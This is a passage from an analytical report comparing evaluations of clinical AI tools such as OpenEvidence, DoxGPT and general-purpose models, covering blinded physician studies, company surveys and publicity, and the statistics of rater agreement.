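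LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes arrived after a model's release. New votes reduce the bias that comes from selecting a lucky score. If the site pools them with the old votes, doubling the total halves that bias. By April 2026, Arena still allowed several private versions per developer, but it marked their scores as preliminary until it had enough new votes. It also required at least 1,000 votes before listing any model and kept a public list of retired models.

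MedArena includes only models already on the market, so developers can't use it to choose among private versions. This restriction is especially valuable because the site is small. Its top rating has a standard error of about 20 points, so if a developer could enter ten identical versions and publish only the best score, that score would be about 31 points too high on average.

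## Two blinded physician studies with opposite results

In two studies from June 2026, physicians judged answers from OpenEvidence and from leading general-purpose models without being told which system had written each answer. OpenEvidence came first on every criterion in one study, but GPT, Gemini and Claude all scored higher than it in the other. Both results are statistically significant, so the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams ran their studies.

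### Comparisons on OpenEvidence's own questions

Feng and colleagues drew their questions from a bank of 3,600 that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence between June 7 and June 14, 2026, with 100 from each of 36 specialties. Half included patient details. They excluded follow-up questions and requests for translation, documentation or summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded each question slightly to remove anything that could identify a person. Many of the published examples are things a doctor might look up between patients, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a mass, or whether oral fluconazole, an antifungal drug, is contraindicated in pregnancy.

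OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 from 36 states took part. Each received up to 18 questions in their own specialty and rated about ten pairs of answers on average. They made 1,156 comparisons on 620 of the OpenEvidence questions and 389 on 187 questions from HealthBench.

For each question, the software drew two systems at random from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, and displayed their answers in the same layout. By random assignment, 100 physicians saw only the text of the answers and 49 also saw the citations. The physicians judged which answer was more accurate, more useful for care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. On each of the five criteria, they could rate the answers about equal, or one somewhat or much better. The median time per pair was 127 seconds, compared with 55 seconds on MedArena, where clinicians made only one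 choice per pair.

The main analysis covers the OpenEvidence questions and the physicians who saw no citations. It gives each system's average win difference against the other three, in percentage points:

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
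| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

On accuracy, OpenEvidence's 95% interval is 18.4 to 30.8. It leads the other systems by roughly 88 rating points, while GPT-5.5 trails its opponents by about 74. The intervals come from resampling questions. When Feng and colleagues resampled physicians instead, OpenEvidence's interval was almost the same (18.4 to 30.7), so its lead doesn't depend on a few physicians with unusual preferences.

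Many of the preferences were mild. When the team counted only "much better" as a win, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 9.6, and Claude's rose to 2.8. Physicians also often saw no difference in accuracy. They rated 45% of the comparisons between Gemini and Claude as ties.

OpenEvidence's widest lead was on source quality, which is odd because these physicians couldn't see any citations. They may have been responding to guidelines named in the text. For example, one answer on blood tests after weight-loss surgery refers to a surgical society's recommendations. They may also have formed a general impression of each answer that influenced all five choices, in which case the five rows of the table mostly reflect the same preference.

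### Single scores on a hospital's questions

The opposite result comes from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) describe the physicians' ratings in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Medicine* published with their article, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The first version of the article used no physicians. It compared the systems on MedQA and HealthBench questions, and GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers. One referee objected that OpenAI had made HealthBench, the grader and one of the leading models, and the journal's editor asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

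The team then took 100 questions that clinicians had asked the hospital's own GPT service during routine care. Twelve US physicians scored answers from six systems: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI (an assistant from the publisher of a medical reference work) and the AI Overview that Google shows with its search results. Three randomly chosen physicians scored each answer, for a total of 1,800 sets of scores.

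In this study, a physician scored each answer separately, from 1 to 4, on clinical correctness, completeness, avoidance of harm and clarity for clinicians, and could also flag it as harmful or as containing a hallucination. No one chose between answers, so there are no win differences, and the published averages can't be converted into Elo ratings.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
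| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the two clinical tools. The differences within the top three and within the bottom three were not statistically significant. UpToDate's score may partly reflect its refusal to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models.

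OpenEvidence fell furthest behind on clarity, where it averaged 2.84, the lowest of the six systems. Its correctness was comparable to the others'. If the overall score is the simple average of the four criteria, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge.

The physicians' comments on low-scoring answers make that conclusion less certain, because physicians complained about omissions from OpenEvidence's answers as well as their presentation. The team sorted 101 comments into types of error, sometimes assigning one comment to several types. Of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, 13 concerned OpenEvidence, which fits the clarity scores. But OpenEvidence also received 12 of the 33 complaints that an answer had left out something critical to safety, while no general-purpose model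 received more than four. It received 15 complaints about incomplete content, while no general-purpose model received more than eight. These counts are rough, because comments were optional and the team devised the categories after reading them.

Neither the harm flags (p = 0.55) nor the hallucination flags (p = 0.42) differed significantly between systems. With 100 questions, the study could have detected only a large difference in either.

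### What differed between the studies

| | Study on OpenEvidence's questions | Hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 620 from OpenEvidence users | 100 from users of a hospital's GPT service |
| Raters | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty | 12 physicians, with no known matching |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
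| OpenEvidence | June 2026 version, through its programming interface | February 2026 version, through the website |
| Judgement | Preference between two answers | Score for one answer |
| Layout | The same for every system | Each system's own |

The two teams also asked about different qualities. Two of Feng and colleagues' five criteria concern references, which OpenEvidence is designed to provide. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that their hospital study didn't assess citations. It did assess clarity, where OpenEvidence did worst, and Feng and colleagues' study did not. The choice of criteria helped OpenEvidence in one study and hurt it in the other. But the studies also disagree on accuracy and completeness, which both asked about. OpenEvidence led on both in Feng and colleagues' study. In the hospital study, it was only comparable on correctness and drew more complaints about missing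 content than any general-purpose model.

Each team took its questions from users of the kind of system that won its study. Clinicians may send different questions to different tools. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, says he uses OpenEvidence to look up simple facts such as a drug dose, but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If many physicians do the same, OpenEvidence's records will contain many look-up questions, and a hospital's GPT service will receive more open-ended ones. If this gave the winning systems an advantage, it would have to extend to general-purpose models as a group, because Gemini, not GPT, scored highest on the questions from the GPT service.

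Both teams used some questions from HealthBench, which came from neither platform. In the hospital study, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 out of 100 on HealthBench and OpenEvidence scored 62.6. But on HealthBench questions in Feng and colleagues' study, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers. Because the results conflict even on questions from the same collection, the source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement.

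This check has two weaknesses. A panel of three language models graded the HealthBench answers in the hospital study, using the benchmark's rubrics, so no physician contradicted Feng and colleagues' raters here. Vishwanath and colleagues also collected OpenEvidence's HealthBench answers in September 2025 and the general-purpose models' in February 2026, which gave those models five more months of development. They collected all the answers to the 100 hospital questions in February.

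**Model versions.** GPT and Claude were newer in Feng and colleagues' study, which should have helped them, but they did worse against OpenEvidence. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the hospital's used a preview version. Gemini scored 0.38 points above OpenEvidence in the hospital's study and lost to it in Feng and colleagues'. If new versions explain the reversal, OpenEvidence must have improved enough between February and June to overtake Gemini. That is possible, but OpenEvidence publishes no version numbers, so outsiders can't check what changed. Web search is an unlikely explanation, because both teams turned it on for the general-purpose models.

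A specialist is more likely than a generalist to spot a wrong dose in their own field. If the general-purpose models made subtle, plausible errors, specialists matched to the question's field would penalise them more than the hospital's physicians did. But such specialists are not typical of the people who ask the questions. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) summarises an October 2026 study in *JAMA* of more than 270 million OpenEvidence queries, in which 70% of surgeons' queries concerned nonsurgical topics. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article about the same study on the site iamedicale.org, reports that the share of queries outside the physician's own field ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties. A cardiologist can judge whether an answer about heart failure is accurate, but may not know what a surgeon needs from it. Feng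 and colleagues also concede that matching should improve judgements of accuracy but may worsen those of clinical utility.

**Paired or single scoring.** A physician who reads one answer alone may not notice what it lacks, but the gap is easy to see beside a fuller answer. The paired format could therefore favour thorough answers, while a separate score for clarity could penalise them. This might explain why GPT-5.5, which usually wrote the shorter answer, did so badly in the paired study. It doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

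One referee suggested that Vishwanath and colleagues, the hospital team, match the length or format of the answers. They declined because verbosity and formatting are part of what clinicians experience when they use a product. Feng and colleagues left the length of the answers alone but gave them all the same formatting, so that physicians could not recognise a system by its appearance. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that the hospital study compared products more or less as clinicians meet them, while the other study compared their texts. Copying answers from a website can also damage their formatting, so Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's programming interface. The hospital team said that the clinical tools had no such public interface.

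Poor layout alone probably does not explain why OpenEvidence fell behind in the hospital study. If its clarity score had been 3.56, the average overall score of the three general-purpose models, instead of 2.84, its overall score would have risen from 3.24 to 3.42, still 0.10 below Claude's. But layout may also have influenced the other scores, since a physician could miss a warning buried in a disorganised answer. Opinions of the layout also vary. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general-purpose models, partly because its layout suits clinicians.

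The two studies differed in all these factors at once, so neither can show how much each contributed. Isolating one factor would mean varying it alone, for instance by asking the same physicians to score the same answers singly and in pairs. Feng and colleagues did compare some subgroups of their data, which provides a limited test of two explanations: that their raters favoured a familiar tool, and that their questions favoured the tool they came from.

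### OpenEvidence's lead among non-users and on other questions

About half of the 149 physicians had an OpenEvidence account. Feng and colleagues calculated the results separately for users and non-users, for HealthBench questions and for the physicians who saw citations:

| Comparisons | OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy | 95% interval | Approximate lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
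| OpenEvidence users | 33.8 | 27.3 to 40.4 | 122 |
| Non-users | 22.6 | 15.4 to 29.7 | 80 |
| HealthBench questions | 14.1 | 3.3 to 25.3 | 49 |
| Main analysis, text only | 24.7 | 18.4 to 30.8 | 88 |
| Text with citations | 35.7 | 27.8 to 43.5 | 130 |

The figures for users and non-users combine both display modes, so they should be compared with each other, not with the main analysis. The HealthBench figure comes from repeating the main analysis on other questions, so it should be compared with the main analysis's figure of 24.7.

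Users gave OpenEvidence a win difference 11.2 percentage points higher than non-users did. If the two groups are independent, the margin of error on that gap is about 10 points, so the gap is probably real but could be very small. Users may recognise OpenEvidence's writing style despite the blinding, or may just be used to it. They may also have become users because they already liked that kind of answer. But non-users preferred OpenEvidence too, so its users' loyalty can't explain why the two studies had opposite results.

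OpenEvidence's lead was 10.6 points smaller on HealthBench questions than on its own users' questions. The margin of error on this difference is about 13 points, so chance could explain it. The HealthBench analysis may also have weighted the pairs of systems differently from the main analysis. When every pair counts equally, the four systems' win differences must add up to zero, as they do in the main analysis, but on HealthBench they add up to −5.9. A smaller lead on HealthBench would be expected if OpenEvidence's own users' questions favoured it, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out an effect of that size.

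The two effects may combine. The HealthBench raters included both users and non-users, so non-users alone would probably have given OpenEvidence a smaller lead on those questions. If they fell below the average by half of the 11.2-point gap, as in the pooled data, the lead would be about 8.5 percentage points, or 30 rating points. The HealthBench interval is wide enough that such a lead could easily be due to chance. Familiar users and favourable questions together could therefore explain a large part of OpenEvidence's advantage, but they don't explain why the hospital's 12 physicians reported a clear disadvantage.

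Showing citations increased OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 10, and its lead on verifiability from 26.2 to 59.7 points. These increases are the study's best evidence that presentation matters, because the team randomly assigned physicians to the two display modes, whereas physicians chose whether to use OpenEvidence. The citations don't change the text of an answer, so the increase on accuracy suggests that physicians trust a statement more when they can see a source for it. The citations may also have revealed which system wrote the answer, which is why Feng and colleagues made the text-only results their main analysis.

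### The effect of answer length

Longer answers did better for every system. The figures below again cover accuracy and pool both display modes:

| System | Win difference when its answer was longer | Win difference when its answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +35.9 | +17.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +7.1 | −20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.1 | −25.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.1 | −23.2 |

OpenEvidence led by about 130 rating points when its answer was longer than its rival's, and by about 60 when it was shorter. It was the only system that won more comparisons than it lost when its answer was shorter. On completeness, the general-purpose models' results depended almost entirely on length. Claude's win difference, for example, was +16.1 when its answer was longer and −39.1 when it was shorter.

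GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, which largely explains why it came last. Averaging the two columns roughly corrects for this by treating each system as if it had written the longer answer half the time. GPT-5.5's win difference on accuracy is then about −11, close to Gemini's −10 and Claude's −7, while OpenEvidence's is +27. Length therefore accounts for most of the gap between GPT-5.5 and the other general-purpose models, but not for OpenEvidence's lead over all three.

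This adjustment assumes that length itself caused the difference, but Feng and colleagues didn't vary length experimentally. A system may write more on questions it knows more about. OpenEvidence was also more likely to be paired with GPT-5.5 when OpenEvidence's answer was longer. Depending on how the analysis weighted the pairs, some of the difference between OpenEvidence's two figures may therefore come from facing a weaker opponent.

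Feng and colleagues asked each general-purpose model the clinical question with little further instruction, and they acknowledge that their results don't show the best these models can do. An instruction to write a fuller answer for a physician might have improved GPT-5.5's standing considerably, and a hospital can add one to its own system.

### Objections to the study on OpenEvidence's questions

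Only 1.2% of the physicians whom OpenEvidence emailed took part. Those who did may like AI tools more than their colleagues, or have more patience for reading long answers. Physicians active on OpenEvidence took part at a rate of 1.6%, compared with 1.0% of those who had never had an account. This difference alone has little effect on the results. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US physicians use it, compared with 52% of the raters. Weighting users and non-users to match that estimate lowers its win difference on accuracy only from about 28 to 27.

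Weighting can't correct for attitudes that the study didn't record. The invitations came from OpenEvidence, and a physician who distrusts the company would have had little reason to answer. The non-users who replied may have liked the company more than most non-users do. Blinding limits this bias, since a physician who can't tell which answer is OpenEvidence's can't deliberately favour it. However, the volunteers may still share a preference for the concise, guideline-based style of a clinical reference tool, and blinding doesn't hide an answer's style.

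Besides sending the emails, OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, carried it out, supplied the questions and paid the physicians. The researchers, who had no affiliation with the company, fixed the statistical analysis in advance, and Feng ran it without knowing which system was which. These precautions protect the analysis but not the earlier steps that the company controlled. Feng and colleagues also point to the consistent results across subgroups, and they have published the questions, answers and ratings so that others can check the answers.

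Two of the researchers, Vishal Patel and Anupam Jena, also worked on the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence's queries. Jena was its corresponding author, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Three of its other authors were OpenEvidence employees, according to *OpenEvidence*. This doesn't contradict the statement that Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with the company, but it does mean that their study doesn't provide evidence solely from people with no working relationship with OpenEvidence.

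### The company's charges against the hospital study

OpenEvidence criticized the hospital study much more harshly than anyone criticized OpenEvidence's own study. Spichak reports that the company wrote to the editors of *Nature Medicine* to demand a retraction and a public apology, and accused the research team of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". The company said that the researchers had asked for access to its programming interface to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused.

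Eric Oermann, a senior member of the hospital team, replied that the researchers stood by their results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal and their institution required. He declined to say more, so it isn't clear from the public record what the team asked for or why. According to TechTarget, the article recommends that hospitals develop their own models using institutional data, and a team building such a model would benefit from that advice. But an interest in the outcome doesn't show that the scores are wrong. The 12 physicians didn't know which system they were scoring, and neither did the 149 physicians in OpenEvidence's survey.

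The company's methodological complaint was that general-purpose models may have seen MedQA and HealthBench questions during training. The referees had raised the same problem, and Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge it. It is a serious objection to the benchmark scores, but the general-purpose models also came out ahead on the hospital's 100 questions, which had never been public. Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, neither of whom took part in the study, considered the ratings of real questions its most convincing part. Ghassemi added that fluent, conversational answers would have given the general-purpose models an advantage with the physicians, which fits OpenEvidence's low score for clarity.

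UpToDate's publisher objected that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. The hospital team released its scoring rubric and some sample questions but kept the other questions private. This keeps those questions out of training data but also prevents Feng and colleagues from finding out exactly why the two studies disagree. The lack of a reference standard is a problem for both studies, since both rely on physicians to judge accuracy.

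The data that Feng and colleagues published make part of the missing experiment possible. An independent team could recruit physicians without OpenEvidence's help, have some score the published answers one at a time on the hospital's rubric, and have others compare the same answers in pairs. If OpenEvidence led in pairs but trailed on single scores, the method of judgement would explain the opposite results. If it led on both, the likelier causes would be the questions, the layout or the version of OpenEvidence. The result would apply to the systems of June 2026, however. OpenEvidence introduced three new models that September (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*), so a hospital choosing a tool now would need new answers as well as new raters.

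## Preference surveys by companies and across countries

The professional network Doximity ran two surveys comparing its own assistant, DoxGPT, with rival tools. Unlike in the blinded studies, physicians knew which tool had written each answer. In *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians entered a clinical question from their own practice into DoxGPT and a rival tool of their choice, then picked the better answer, with no option to declare a tie. They marked the difference as "nearly the same", "bit better", "much better" or "far better" and explained their choice. *Resident Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) repeats the design with residents, who are doctors still in specialist training.

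| | Physicians | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2025 to January 2026 | October 2025 to April 2026 |
| Comparisons | 1,315 | 4,688 |
| Chose DoxGPT | 61% | 69% |
| Chose OpenEvidence | 26% | 24% |
| Chose ChatGPT | 10% | 6% |
| Marked "nearly the same" or "bit better" | 67% | 64% |

Doximity paid the raters, who were all members of its network and had never used DoxGPT. They visited each platform themselves, so they knew which tool they were judging.

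### Why 61% against 26% is not a head-to-head score

Doximity reports that physicians favoured DoxGPT at more than twice the rate of its nearest competitor. But DoxGPT took part in all 1,315 comparisons, while OpenEvidence took part only when a rater selected it for comparison, and Doximity doesn't publish how often that happened. This difference could produce a twofold gap between equally good chatbots. If DoxGPT and its rivals were equally good and raters selected OpenEvidence for half the comparisons, DoxGPT would win 50% of all comparisons and OpenEvidence 25%.

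The published shares do set some limits. OpenEvidence won 26% of all comparisons, so it must have taken part in at least that many. ChatGPT and the remaining tools won 13%, so OpenEvidence can have taken part in at most 87%. Between those limits, its record against DoxGPT could be almost anything:

| OpenEvidence's share of comparisons | Its wins against DoxGPT | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | OpenEvidence leads by 108 points |
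| 52% | 50% | level |
| 65% | 40% | DoxGPT leads by 70 points |
| 87% | 30% | DoxGPT leads by 148 points |

Only the last row matches the ratio of 61 to 26, and it requires DoxGPT to have lost every comparison with ChatGPT and the other tools. The survey supports the simpler claim that DoxGPT won 61% of comparisons against all its rivals together, which corresponds to a lead of 78 rating points, or 139 among the residents. Even this lead depends on how often raters picked each rival.

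Raters probably chose a tool they already used. If they were attached to it, as OpenEvidence's users seemed to be in Feng and colleagues' study, DoxGPT won despite a bias against it. However, doctors who are content with their usual tool may be less willing to sign up to test another, which would have favored DoxGPT. The survey can't show which effect was larger.

### Small differences between named tools

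About two-thirds of the comparisons ended in "nearly the same" or "bit better", which Doximity attributes to the tools' similar sources and underlying models. Each of these still counted as a win. The 61% is a share of all 1,315 comparisons, although Doximity describes it as the result "when a preference was expressed". The company reports the two mildest options as one figure, so outsiders can't tell how many comparisons were effectively ties.

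Physicians also called DoxGPT's answer much or far better more often than the rival's, in 24% of comparisons versus 10%. If every milder preference counted as a tie, DoxGPT's lead would fall from 78 points to about 49. Residents strongly preferred DoxGPT's answer in 29% of comparisons and the rival's in 7%, and counting their milder preferences as ties would reduce its lead from 139 points to 78.

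When raters must choose between two nearly identical answers, other features of the tools can influence their choice. The reasons Doximity lists for choosing DoxGPT include access to the full text of over 2,000 journals, a built-in drug reference that isn't generated by a language model, easier formatting, faster responses and no full-screen banner ads. OpenEvidence is free and earns its money from advertising (Lazarus, 2026, *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence*). A doctor with a patient waiting has good reason to prefer a fast tool without ads, but the survey asked which AI answered the question best, and ads don't make an answer less accurate. Doximity doesn't report how many raters gave each reason, so the effect of speed and ads on the 61% is unknown.

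Paying raters is a bigger concern when they can see the product names. Doximity says it did not reward any particular answer, but raters may still be generous to a product whose maker is paying them. Their inexperience with DoxGPT could have affected the results in either direction. They may have found it awkward to use, but they also had no time to discover its mistakes, while they may have known their usual tool's mistakes well.

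Doximity acknowledges that familiarity, interface differences and payment may have influenced the ratings. It argues that the sample is broadly representative because over 80% of US clinicians are members. That would follow if members had been picked at random and most had taken part, but Doximity doesn't report a response rate. In Feng and colleagues' study, the response rate was only 1.2%.

The results by specialty are less certain than Doximity suggests. DoxGPT's share ranged from 67% in gastroenterology, with 115 comparisons, to 56% in neurology, with 187. Doximity writes that DoxGPT did best with specialists who benefit from niche journals, but neurologists, who also have plenty of niche journals, chose it less often than family doctors did (59%). Even if every comparison were independent, the 11-point gap between gastroenterology and neurology would have a margin of error of about 11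 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest of five specialties is more likely to be large by chance. The margin may be wider if some physicians made many of the 1,315 comparisons, and Doximity doesn't say how many physicians took part.

The residents' survey is more than three times as large, and its 69% would have a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points if the votes were independent. But a larger sample can't separate the effect of answer quality on the votes from the effects of speed, ads and names.

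### A blinded survey of 52 physicians

In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, published in January 2026, Brooks, Blankson and colleagues had physicians rank answers to patients' questions without knowing the source of each answer. The questions came from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where moderators check doctors' credentials, and each had one answer from a verified physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta AI. Between March and May 2025, 52 physicians each ranked the answers to three questions, with the answers shown in random order. That should have produced 156 rankings, but the analysis includes 150, and Brooks and colleagues don't explain the difference.

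GPT-4 had the best average rank, 1.63, followed by Meta AI at 1.83 and the physicians at 2.53. Random ranking would have given each an average of about 2. GPT-4's answer ranked above the physician's in 118 of the 150 rankings, a lead of 227 rating points, and above Meta AI's in 86, a lead of 51 points. If the rankings are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 68 points for the first lead and 56 for the second. GPT-4's lead over the physicians is therefore clear, but its lead over Meta AI could be due to chance.

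The result doesn't show that GPT-4 gives better advice than a doctor in a clinic. The physicians on Reddit were volunteers writing to strangers, and Brooks and colleagues note that their replies were often less structured and more conversational. But the team drew the questions from recent posts with highly rated physician answers, so the chatbots weren't compared with the forum's worst replies. The invitation told raters that the study compared physicians with AI, and many could probably guess from the style which answer a person had written.

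The survey was meant to compare regions, but it had too few raters outside North America:

| Region | Physicians | GPT-4's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 25 | 1.55 |
| Africa | 13 | 1.59 |
| Asia | 8 | 1.91 |

Three more physicians were from the Asia-Pacific region, and one each was from Europe, the Americas outside North America, and "other". Brooks and colleagues list Asia among the regions with the most pronounced preference for GPT-4, but its average rank there, 1.91, is close to the 2 that random ranking would give. With about 24 rankings from eight physicians, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.6 to 2.2, so the Asian physicians may have liked GPT-4 as much as the North Americans did or had no preference for it.

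Meta AI came first in Europe and the Americas, each represented by one physician. The abstract gives its average rank as 1.33 in Europe and 1.75 in the Americas, while the main text gives 1.67 for both. The 1.75 can't be right, because each physician ranked the chatbots on three questions, and an average of three whole numbers must end in .00, .33 or .67.

Brooks and colleagues ran no statistical tests comparing regions and warn that the differences are only descriptive, yet they conclude that the preference for chatbots was consistent across continents. For Europe, that conclusion depends on three rankings by one person. The survey supports only the narrower conclusion that a few dozen mostly young physicians, half of them in North America, preferred two chatbots' answers to those of doctors on Reddit.

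### Physician preference in company publicity

On February 5, 2026, the day Doximity published its physician survey, its chief executive, Jeff Tangney, told investors it was a "head-to-head trial of over 1,300 high-prescribing physicians", according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Doximity Q3 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). The published report counts 1,315 comparisons, not physicians, so his figure is right only if almost nobody made more than one. It also doesn't describe the raters as high prescribers. The raters chose the rivals, so the survey wasn't a head-to-head trial against any one competitor. Fierce Healthcare's *Doximity CEO bullish on winning the AI market in 2026* repeated the figure of over 1,300 physicians and the 61% to 26% comparison.

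On July 20, OpenEvidence (2026) made a different claim, based on what physicians use. It announced that physicians had chosen it "over every other AI chatbot combined" in an independent Stanford-Harvard study. That study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), mainly tests AI systems for harmful advice but also includes a randomized trial. In the trial, 101 physicians each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat that the researchers supplied, and two with any resource they liked. OpenEvidence calls the free choices "revealed preference", economists' term for preferences inferred from what people choose.

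According to the company, physicians used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of the free-choice responses and all other "external" AI tools in 19.8%. The 101 physicians each had two such cases, for a total of 202 responses, so the percentages represent 45 and 40 responses. If physicians had been equally likely to use either, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time.

The word "external" also appears to exclude the supplied GPT-5.4 chat. The NOHARM team analysed 222 cases in which 72 physicians used that chat. Those physicians had only 144 cases in the part of the trial designed for it, and the no-AI part forbade its use. Unless some physicians broke the rules, at least 78 of the 222 cases must therefore have come from the free-choice part. Those 78 would be at least 39% of the free-choice responses, well above OpenEvidence's 22.3%, and the company's headline would be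 wrong. This wouldn't prove that physicians prefer GPT-5.4, since the chat was already in front of them, but convenience affects the use of OpenEvidence too.

The company argues that physicians "do not return to tools that fail them", but a physician may never learn of a failure, such as a chatbot leaving out a necessary test, particularly if the patient goes elsewhere. In an analysis it ran after seeing the data, the NOHARM team found that only some of the tools physicians chose in the free-choice part of the trial were associated with better plans.

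OpenEvidence's attitude to the study is mixed. In its announcement, the company says the NOHARM benchmark results aren't peer reviewed and deserve "a grain of salt", but it presents the physicians' choices as something no benchmark can capture. Both come from the same paper, which had not passed peer review. Nine days later, Lazarus quoted OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, dismissing the study for lacking peer review. Nadler was disputing a ranking that put Doximity's current assistant, Ask, ahead of OpenEvidence.

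Doximity had announced that ranking on July 15. In the accompanying blog post, *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, Mullie (2026) adds that more than 150 health systems have deployed the company's AI tools, and treats such adoption as part of the evidence that a system has earned physicians' trust. But hospitals sign the contracts for these tools, and they also consider privacy and price. In February, Tangney had said that contracts with over 100 health systems gave some 180,000 clinicians access, but that figure doesn't show how many of them used or preferred the tools. A version of the post dated October 19 no longer mentions OpenEvidence. The next day, Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that the companies had settled their lawsuits against each other, which may explain the change.

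Usage figures also need checking. In July 2025, OpenEvidence said that more than 40% of US physicians logged in daily, which would be about 400,000 of the country's roughly one million physicians. In the same announcement, it reported about 358,000 consultations per workday, fewer than one for each physician supposedly logging in. Either many physicians logged in without asking anything, or the 40% included people who used the site less often than daily.

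There is better evidence that OpenEvidence is popular. The *JAMA* study of its records counted 703,265 active users in June 2026, up from 355 in January 2024, according to Harvard Medical School. They include nurse practitioners and physician assistants as well as physicians. The count shows that clinicians use the tool, but not whether they compared it with anything else or whether its answers were right. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said there was still little information on how doctors' use of AI affects patients.

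## How far physicians agree with each other and with automated judges

A chatbot's rating pools the votes of many physicians, but two physicians who compare the same answers often disagree about which is better. Agreement statistics measure how often they make the same choice, corrected for chance. The same statistics can show whether a language model could replace physicians as the judge, which would be much faster and cheaper.

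### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose two physicians judge the same 100 pairs of answers from chatbots A and B, with no ties allowed:

| | Physician 2 picks A | Physician 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 picks A | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Physician 1 picks B | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs. However, each picks A 75% of the time, so even if they voted independently, both would pick A on 56.25% of pairs and both would pick B on 6.25%, for a total of 62.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

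kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each physician had picked A only half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of 0.40.

Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters. On an ordered scale, weighted kappa also accounts for how far apart two ratings are. With quadratic weights, a difference of two steps counts four times as much as a difference of one. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the ratings at random. It can handle missing ratings, which is useful when each physician scores only some of the answers.

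Agreement on medical diagnoses provides a comparison. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79 counted as very good and one below 0.20 as unacceptable. The kappa for major depression was 0.28, which was rated "questionable".

### How much physicians agreed

In the blinded comparison of OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models, Feng and colleagues report that physicians who judged the same pair of answers agreed 74.1% to 76.9% of the time, depending on the criterion. They counted two ratings as agreeing if they were within one step of each other on the five-step scale. Two physicians therefore agreed if one called answer A somewhat better and the other called the answers about equal, although a rating system would record the first judgment as a win for A and the second as a tie.

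Counting ratings within one step of each other as agreement makes chance agreement common. Two ratings on a five-step scale can combine in 25 ways, and 13 of these are within one step (five exact matches and eight neighbouring pairs). Two physicians choosing steps uniformly at random would therefore agree 52% of the time. Real ratings cluster in the middle, which raises this figure. If 40% of ratings are "about equal", 20% are "somewhat better" on each side and 10% are "much better" on each side, independent ratings agree 66% of the time. Agreement of 75% would then be nine percentage points above chance.

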